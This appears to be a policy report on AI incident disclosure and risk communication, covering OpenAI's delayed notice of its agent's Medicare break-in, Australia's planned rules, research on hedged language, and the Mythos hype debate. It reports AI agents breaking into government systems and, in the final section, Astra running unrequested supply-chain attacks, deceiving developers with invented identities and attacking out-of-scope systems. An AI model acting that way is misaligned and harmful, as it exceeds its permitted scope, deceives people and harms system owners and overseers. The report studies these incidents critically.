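Kwon also abandoned the company's reason for the delay. In September, OpenAI had said it needed to validate the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and send regular updates, and it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

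The Medicare email is weak support for the usual argument for waiting, which is that early notices will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI had at least 29 days to investigate, and its statement about credentials still didn't hold up. A notice in August, marked as preliminary, would have carried the same risk of error and given the agency an extra month to investigate for itself.

Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He may have meant to reassure his audience that the agent had done nothing extraordinary, but a security official could worry that a less capable model might also manage an unsophisticated attack.

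According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. How much this should reassure Australians depends on how thorough the review was.

### Did the wording make a difference?

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. The dates show where the time went.

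| Stage | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not detected the activity |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| From the email to its discovery in the inbox | 35.5 hours | A public inbox that staff checked once a day |
| From discovery to confirmation of the flaw | About 4 days | Triage and validation, including a weekend |
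| From confirmation to the prime minister's office | About 4 days | Escalation within the government |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days (90%). Different wording in the September email could not have recovered any of those 83 days. If OpenAI had sent the same text to the same inbox on 12 August, and the government had still taken nine days, Albanese's office would have known by 21 August.

The choice of channel could have affected at most the last nine days. A call to a senior official or the National Cyber Security Coordinator would have bypassed the public inbox and probably avoided much of the escalation. OpenAI was responsible for choosing the inbox, and Services Australia for how often it was checked.

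The agency's once-a-day check directly caused a delay of only a day and a half, but that is a long time to leave a report of a serious flaw unread. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that AI had cut the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. By his figure, the email went unopened for more than three times as long as an attacker would need to exploit a newly found flaw. OpenAI's 29 days look much worse by the same measure.

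The wording could have affected the response only during the seven and a half days or so after someone opened the message, and there is some evidence that it did. OpenAI reported a "vulnerability", staff set out to confirm that "the vulnerability is valid", and the agency's security chief told his colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". Staff seem to have passed the label up the organisation without the news that an AI model had already broken in.

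This evidence is suggestive at best. Staff who handle tips from the public may call every tip a potential vulnerability, whatever the sender called it. The agency had the whole email, including the passage about running instructions and reading files, and its staff began repairs quickly. The wording also can't easily explain the four days after they confirmed the flaw.

A blunter opening would probably still have saved some time, because a duty officer who reads "One of our AI models broke into your server in June" can call a superior without first reproducing the flaw. The email's cheerful sign-off, which got much of TechRadar's attention, probably made no practical difference.

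### In defence of a dull email

Security researchers normally write vulnerability notifications in flat, technical language. Dramatic wording can make a genuine warning look like a scam or an attempt at extortion. As a good notification should, OpenAI's email described the flaw and its effects, offered evidence and suggested a repair.

OpenAI also sent the disclosure to the address Services Australia had set up for such messages. Ministers would soon lose patience with a company that phoned them about every flaw its models found. The disclosure's restrained tone also fits the government's conclusion that the direct harm was minor.

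This defence is unconvincing because OpenAI's model did more than find a weakness. It broke in and took files, and the company reporting the weakness was also responsible for the model. TechRadar makes a similar point about the channel, which suits an ordinary person who finds a flaw but is an odd choice for a large company reporting what its own model did.

The owner of a system also has to respond differently to a break-in than to a vulnerability. Repairing the flaw prevents further break-ins through it but doesn't show what the intruder took. Staff have to preserve logs before the system deletes them, replace any exposed passwords and keys, check connected systems, and decide whether to inform ministers and the police. Being asked only to investigate a vulnerability doesn't prompt them to take most of these steps.

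The disclosure fell short even as a vulnerability report, which is meant to get flaws fixed quickly. OpenAI had a record of the weakness by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September. It could have sent a short technical notice straight away and a full account of the intrusion later.

### The rapid review and the planned law

Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident and the government's handling of it. In late 2026 the government released the review's 18 recommendations and said it had accepted all of them and begun to put them into effect. It has not published the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

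"Accepted" can give the wrong impression of how far the government has got. Several of the recommendations ask officials to consider a change, so the government can accept them without committing itself to the change. The main measures in the package were at these stages when it was announced:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bound incident reporting | Require developers to report breaches and other harm caused by AI within a set time, with some protection from penalties for those who report promptly | Accepted; the government had not made the deadline clear |
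| AI safety regulator | Penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly | Announced; planned as part of the national AI standards |
| Independent model assessments | Let the AI Safety Institute assess models | Announced as part of the same plan |
| Penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" | Make the worst breaches of the rules a crime | Accepted as an option to consider |
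| "Failure to prevent" offence | Punish a developer whose model causes harm if the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Accepted as an option to consider |
| Engagement with leading AI companies | Give Australia more influence over the technology and its safeguards | Accepted; the government is already encouraging companies to train models in Australia |

News reports sometimes confused these stages. HeadTopics wrote in one paragraph that the government had accepted "the creation of a criminal offence", but correctly wrote in another that departments would work with the police to consider options.

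UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays a report by the Guardian, lists six duties the Australian government will consider imposing on AI companies. The companies would have to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, notify the government of incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, and respond to changes in standards.

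The government expected to announce further details of its national standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them to parliament in 2027. That was slightly later than planned in September, when ABC reported that the government wanted to introduce the bill before the end of the year.

OpenAI's phrase "actions we did not intend" is a natural defence if a crime requires intent. It would be a much weaker defence to the proposed offence of failing to prevent harm, which would depend on the steps the company had taken. Burke said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

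After the incident, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff. Preventive steps were therefore possible, but a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have taken them before June.

OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment for the Medicare incident itself. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Because the police had not investigated, their statement does not clear the company. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

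A reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days more easily than the 54 days before them, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. Lawmakers will have to decide whether the deadline runs from when an employee first sees signs of an incident or from when the company has confirmed it. If it runs from confirmation, a developer could still spend weeks "validating and investigating the facts" without missing the deadline.

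The protection for prompt reports should encourage companies to report before they are certain. Albanese also said that the standards would require a proper method of notification, which should prevent the next report from being sent to a public inbox. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. But the measures announced so far deal mainly with when and how a company must report, so a developer could meet a short deadline, use the right channel and still call a break-in a "security vulnerability".

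## How do people interpret hedged statements about risk?

Staff in the Medicare case saw only one version of the email, so the case can't show how much the phrase "security vulnerability" affected the response. Experiments can measure the effect of wording by describing the same fact differently to randomly chosen groups. Most of this research concerns climate reports, official statistics and personal misconduct, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

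### What odds does "a serious possibility" convey?

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer "somewhat jolted" the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

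Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance, so they had approved the same sentence without agreeing on what it meant. A company's safety advisers could approve "cannot rule out" in the same way.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%. He listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". On that scale, OpenAI's statement that "we now believe" Astra meets the Critical threshold would imply about a one-in-four chance that it doesn't. OpenAI may have meant something much closer to certainty, but readers can't tell from the verb alone.

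Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances the analyst could not estimate at all, which is close to how developers use "cannot rule out". He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it might not if analysts had already used it so often for minor matters that readers paid less attention to it. Developers could weaken "cannot rule out" in the same way.

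Some of Kent's colleagues thought the scale gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent admitted there was truth in this, and later experiments support his colleagues.

### Words with and without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale much like Kent's. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a range of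 percentages beside each probability term.

| Term | IPCC's definition | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the terms appeared without numbers, readers interpreted the extreme ones as less extreme than intended. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was more than three times the panel's upper limit, and no lower than the estimate for "unlikely". Several of the "unlikely" sentences contained confusing double negatives, but these probably don't explain the result, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

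The table of definitions helped only a little. Volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each term allowed. Excluding "more likely than not", these ranges fitted the panel's definitions 13.5% of the time for volunteers with the table and 6.1% for those without it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the defined range from 53% to 41%.

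The pattern also appears outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of interpretations matched the panel's meaning, and even when people also saw the numerical definitions, only 40% did.

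Changing the definitions may help about as much as printing them. Budescu and other colleagues based new boundaries for the four terms on how Americans use them in daily life, then tested the boundaries against British and Australian readers' interpretations. About 40% of those interpretations fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's.

These misreadings can make a danger seem larger as well as smaller. If a developer thinks a disaster has a 2% chance and calls it "very unlikely", readers like the Illinois volunteers may worry more than the developer intended. They may worry too little if it writes that a model is "very likely" to help attackers. Readers could also miss the difference between Anthropic's "very low" and "low" ratings of misalignment risk, although Budescu and colleagues did not test those terms.

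Individual interpretations also vary widely around the average. Juanchich (2020), in *Negations in Uncertainty Lexicon*, notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. Readers may disagree at least as much about "cannot rule out", which fits almost any probability.

A hedge can also change what people think of the experts. A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents found that certain IPCC terms made the public think scientists were "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible", according to *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025). A developer that hedges because its tests were limited may similarly lead readers to think its experts disagree.

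### What do breach letters say, and what do people do?

Data-breach letters resemble AI incident reports more closely than climate assessments do, because the company writing the letter may be to blame. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, analysed 161 notifications that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018, chosen at random from 326 usable ones in a public database kept by Maryland's attorney general.

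A standard formula based on word and sentence length rated 158 of the letters "fairly difficult" or "difficult". The median letter had 1,575 words, about six minutes' reading, and recommended eight protective actions. The letters usually didn't indicate which actions mattered most. One of the most effective is a credit freeze, which stops anyone from opening new credit in the person's name, but companies often mentioned it only in an appendix.

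| Feature | Letters (of 161) |
|---|---|
| Hedged on whether the breach had affected the recipient, with words such as "may" | 112 (70%) |
| Claimed to have no evidence that anyone had misused the data | 64 (40%) |
| Gave a date or period for the breach | 103 (64%) |
| Connected the stolen data with specific ways of misusing it | 9 (6%) |

Zou and colleagues conclude that companies used hedges to play down the risks. This is probably right for some of the letters, but a company often doesn't know whose data an intruder took. The researchers had only the letters, so they couldn't tell an honest "may" from an evasive one. Their criticism of "no evidence" of misuse is stronger, because someone could misuse the data later even if the claim is true, and recipients who aren't warned of this may put off protecting themselves.

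The study didn't measure what recipients did, but earlier research it reviews suggests that many do little. In a 2014 survey by the Ponemon Institute, 32% of people said they ignored breach notices. Ten days after the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, fewer than 1% of people had frozen their credit. People were more willing to accept help that took little effort. In a 2016 survey by RAND, 62% said they had accepted free credit monitoring.

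Evidence is mixed on whether clearer wording would change this. Some people who received Equifax's notice complained that "may have been impacted" left them unsure whether the breach had affected them. Another study found that clear evidence of being affected encouraged people to sign up for fraud protection. But these people may also have been in more danger, so the wording may not be why they signed up. A study of notices about stolen passwords found that most of the notices worried people but did not lead them to plan to change their passwords.

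Later work has not settled the matter. In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer and Zou still describe consumers as rarely taking the recommended steps. Shen (2022) surveyed how people understand the terms used in breach notices. In a pilot with 22 people, many of those shown isolated sentences focused on the missing background, so the main survey used a full scenario about a bank. People's reactions to a single phrase may therefore be a poor guide to how they will read a whole notice.

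In the most useful experiment, researchers would randomly send breach victims either a hedged letter or a plain one and record what the victims did next. A search found no such study.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer may leave out its uncertainty for fear that readers will trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether they do. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

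On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when uncertainty was not mentioned, 4.31 when it was given as a range and 3.51 when it was stated in a sentence. Trust in the report's writers barely changed with the range but fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the sentence.

The researchers pooled the first four experiments and measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21, while the range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 and trust in its source by only 0.03.

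The range gave readers more information than the verbal hedge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using numbers instead of words. With the range, readers knew the unemployment figure could be wrong by about 5% either way, whereas "somewhat" could suggest a much larger error. People who trusted the figure less after reading the verbal hedge may have been responding sensibly to its vagueness.

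Numerical statements of uncertainty can also reduce trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" had no significant effect on trust in the figure, but adding "±99,000", which describes the same range, reduced it by about half a point. Calling the number "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as more uncertain. A developer could use such a word to acknowledge uncertainty without most readers noticing.

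In the fifth experiment, the researchers randomly showed readers of the BBC News website one of three versions of a real article from October 2019. The versions gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those shown the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain than those shown the plain number did, but there was no significant difference in their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research with similar findings.

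Experiments disagree about whether readers notice how much uncertainty a statement expresses. People gave narrower ranges themselves when Budescu and colleagues showed them narrower ranges. But when van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved a range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not clearly change. The two studies asked for different things, and someone can repeat a range accurately without knowing whether it is wide for an unemployment figure. Readers of a system card may have the same difficulty with a confidence interval for uplift, because few of them know how wide one usually is.

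These results weaken the case for hiding uncertainty, particularly when a developer could give a range. But the experiments mostly concerned official statistics, which civil servants have no obvious reason to slant. Readers may be less generous to a company that admits uncertainty about the safety of a product it wants to sell.

### Disclosing bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone confesses to wrongdoing before anyone else reveals it. Research in law, marketing and psychology has generally found that people judge wrongdoers more favourably when they do this. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, examined what else a confession should include.

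In one study's main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself. In some versions he also explained why he was confessing, how his team had found the problem after an "extensive investigation", or both. Across this and five similar experiments, either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible than a confession without one, though not more expert.

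The explanations added no substantive facts about the wrongdoing, so a company could gain trust by describing how carefully it investigated an incident without revealing more about the harm. For example, OpenAI's statement that it had searched "billions" of runs after the Hugging Face attack helps readers judge how thorough the search was, but not what the model took from the Medicare portal.

Openness about the wrongdoing itself also seems to help. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which detailed confessions improved people's opinion of the wrongdoer more than vague ones. But they report that crisis advisers often avoid giving details early because the facts may change. Lawyers can add to this reluctance. *How to tell the crisis* describes companies delaying disclosure or staying silent for fear of the legal and social consequences.

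The studies disagree about which companies benefit from disclosing a crisis before others do. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure made no difference for companies with a good reputation but considerably reduced the damage for others. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), Lee found that it worked better among people with a strong attachment to the brand. These results could both hold if respected companies have little trust to regain and loyal customers are looking for a reason to forgive. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and suggest that culture also affects how well self-disclosure works.

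Lee also found that disclosing a crisis first did not change how severe people thought it was, so a company can gain trust without making the harm look smaller. Going first was less effective when people knew the message was meant to persuade them, which may limit the benefit for an AI developer whose alarming announcements readers already suspect of being advertisements. OpenAI gave up the chance to be the first to tell the Australian public about the Medicare break-in, and the prime minister announced it instead.

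### Do these findings apply to expert agencies?

The same search, which was not exhaustive, found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests how officials or the public interpret AI companies' risk statements. The closest was *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which examines how risky Americans think advanced AI is, how much they trust companies and government, and how these views relate to their support for regulation. It doesn't test the effect of wording.

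The findings on verbal probability probably apply best to AI disclosures, since Kent's misunderstanding was between professionals who cared a great deal about the answer. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Both accounts are decades old, and Kent's is an anecdote about a small group. Still, they give little reason to think expertise alone would lead a cybersecurity official and an AI developer to attach the same odds to "cannot rule out".

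Unlike the public, officials can ask the company what it meant. Kent discovered the problem only because a reader asked him. But Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a term as they do, so an official may not realise there is anything to ask.

The research on breach letters is a weaker guide to how agencies will behave. Consumers have to use their own time to guard against a harm that may never affect them, whereas incident responders are paid to investigate. An agency is therefore less likely to ignore a notice altogether, but it could still start with the wrong task, as Services Australia's staff may have done when they set out to confirm a "vulnerability".

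The trust experiments are harder to apply to regulators because most of them measured people's opinions after reading a single short text. A regulator deals with the same company for years and can see which of its earlier statements proved true. Regulators may more readily forgive an honest range that proves too narrow than a confident statement that proves false, but these experiments did not test that.

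## Do officials believe a company that says its own model is dangerous?

A developer can also lead readers to overestimate a danger. When a company warns about its own model, it may be reporting what it found. It may be advertising, because a model that can break into almost any system sounds worth paying for. Or it may want rules that favor it, such as a requirement to run tests that smaller rivals can't afford. More than one explanation can be true at once, and a warning that helps sales can still be accurate.

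A company's warning should worry an official more if the company would rarely issue the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose an official puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%, and the company would warn about 90% of dangerous models. The warning raises that chance to only about 27% if the company would also warn about 60% of harmless models to get attention, but to about 69% if it would warn about just 10% of them.

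Officials can't observe that habit directly, so they have to judge it from past warnings. Sceptics usually mention OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a text-writing model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, then released increasingly large versions, ending with the full model that November. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so many people remember the warning as a false alarm, although OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that the people behind the 2019 announcement included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic.

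### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

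Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small units of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

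The announcement supports all three explanations. Software makers had already patched the flaws that Anthropic described, so outsiders could check them. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let anyone confirm what it had known in April. Both steps are signs of candour. But the post also includes benchmark scores and prices, as an advertisement would. It argues, too, that the new capabilities are another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would suit an American AI company.

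Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is only weak evidence that its warnings were sincere, because the restriction may have cost it little. Some of the largest possible customers got the model anyway, and Marcus says that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement. *Against credulous AI hype* disputes the argument that the company showed sincerity by giup sales. It quotes one supporter of that argument, Wiblin, who noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, so customers clearly wanted its models. The independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasons on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

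### How quickly did officials react?

The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure the bankers knew about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They arranged the meeting on short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for another event.

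The meeting took place within hours of the public announcement, so the announcement's wording can't have had much to do with it. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". So the officials were probably acting on what the company had told them in private. The public record doesn't show whether any US agency had tested the model by then.

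Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's post describes the restriction as the company's own decision, in place until there are better safeguards. In Hassett's account, the government had more control over the risk, which it had learned about from Anthropic.

Parts of the government acted on Anthropic's warning even though another part distrusted the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court, so the administration had little reason to do it a favour. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* observed that the Treasury and the Fed were treating a company at odds with the administration as a key partner.

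Canada's central bank met the country's major banks on 10 April. Four days later Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He wanted regulators to find out the model's implications quickly, which didn't require him to believe everything Anthropic had claimed.

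That week finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, but Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the Financial Stability Board, the group of global regulators he chairs.

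### "We were played"

The day after the announcement, Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. His reasons were that Anthropic had tested the model against software with "sandboxing", a barrier that confines hostile code, turned off; that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting; and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He wrote that "to a certain degree" he felt "we were played".

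The computer scientist and writer Newport made a similar case from Anthropic's own figures in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which he considered "solid incremental progress". Mythos Preview also failed about half as often, so the gain can sound modest or dramatic depending on whether a writer counts successes or failures.

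The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the fear around the model mostly "marketing hype" and said many smaller models were just as capable (*Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*). Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had a commercial reason to dismiss a rival's claims, and OpenAI issued a similar warning about its own model less than four months later.

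In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus credits Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and quotes a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from advertising. Both see this difficulty as a reason for government oversight, and Marcus does not conclude that governments should ignore such warnings.

In June, Anthropic released a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos to the public. Marcus took this as the last step in a routine he called "scare, hype, release". The release also fits Anthropic's April statement that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, so it isn't enough evidence to decide between the two accounts.

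### The independent test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was better placed than most sceptics to judge the claim because it had access to the model and had been testing other models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

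Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. However, it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

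These results are evidence against the idea that the warning was mostly marketing, but they also support part of Marcus's case. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

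AISI had not checked Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. The evidence for that claim comes from the patches, the hashes and the companies using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that those companies had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. AISI's comparison on the simulated network also could not settle Schneier's claim about smaller models, because it covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

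In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a model no better than the first version would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

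OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in the same round. This supports both Marcus's view that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of the field and Anthropic's prediction that such capabilities would soon spread, which was its reason for giving defenders a head start. Testing a model can't show why a company publicised it, but even if the April announcement was an advertisement, much of its description of the danger was true.

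### One result, two official descriptions

In a letter to business leaders on 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), British ministers said that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same finding in a letter to operators of essential services, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). Ofcom wrote that the model was "incrementally more capable", then called this "a clear escalation". Neither letter mentions AISI's doubt about well-defended systems.

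The ministers were also more definite about the trend than AISI. They wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. In a May post, AISI gave its February estimate of the doubling time as 4.7 months and said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had started a faster trend.

Despite the difference between "substantially" and "incrementally", the ministers and Ofcom asked for much the same thing in their letters. The ministers wanted boards to discuss cyber risk and companies to adopt the government's existing security scheme. Ofcom pointed operators to their existing duties and to official guidance. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority went further in describing the danger, saying that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve. But they added that their statement, published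 on the FCA website, was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

Officials could act before deciding how far to believe Anthropic, partly because installing updates, keeping backups and rehearsing for an attack are worth doing even if Mythos was overhyped. They would have needed more confidence to impose mandatory rules, which do more harm if the warning is wrong.

Some recipients of the warnings were soon reassured. On 22 April, 15 days after Anthropic's announcement, a group of British financial institutions convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

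### Astra and the White House

OpenAI told the US administration about its concerns over Astra before announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. A White House official confirmed that the company had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI model?*. At the time, the administration was working on a process for reviewing powerful models before release.

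Altman told Axios that officials had reviewed Astra, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The review was voluntary and could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether officials confirmed OpenAI's finding, disagreed with it or simply accepted it.

Semafor's *View* argued that the secrecy was less sinister than it looked, because the government didn't yet have much method to hide and mainly wanted early notice of what was coming. If so, the review depended heavily on what companies chose to tell the government.

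OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and nothing as public as April's meetings seems to have followed. Officials may have seen no need for an emergency meeting because they had known for weeks. They may also have been paying more attention to the Hugging Face attack, or have become used to warnings.

Alongside the release, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence on 3 September, including AI tools and training for operators of essential US services, and warned that AI-enabled attacks would increase, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI later cited its own models' break-ins as evidence that the whole industry needed stricter standards, and urged governments to put advanced AI "into defenders' hands". These may be good policies,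 but they would spread responsibility for OpenAI's failures across its competitors and increase demand for products like its own.

### What AISI found in Astra

AISI's September test looked at whether Astra would carry out an attack nobody had asked for, whereas OpenAI's Critical rating concerns what the model can do. In a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, slipping harmful code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

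Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

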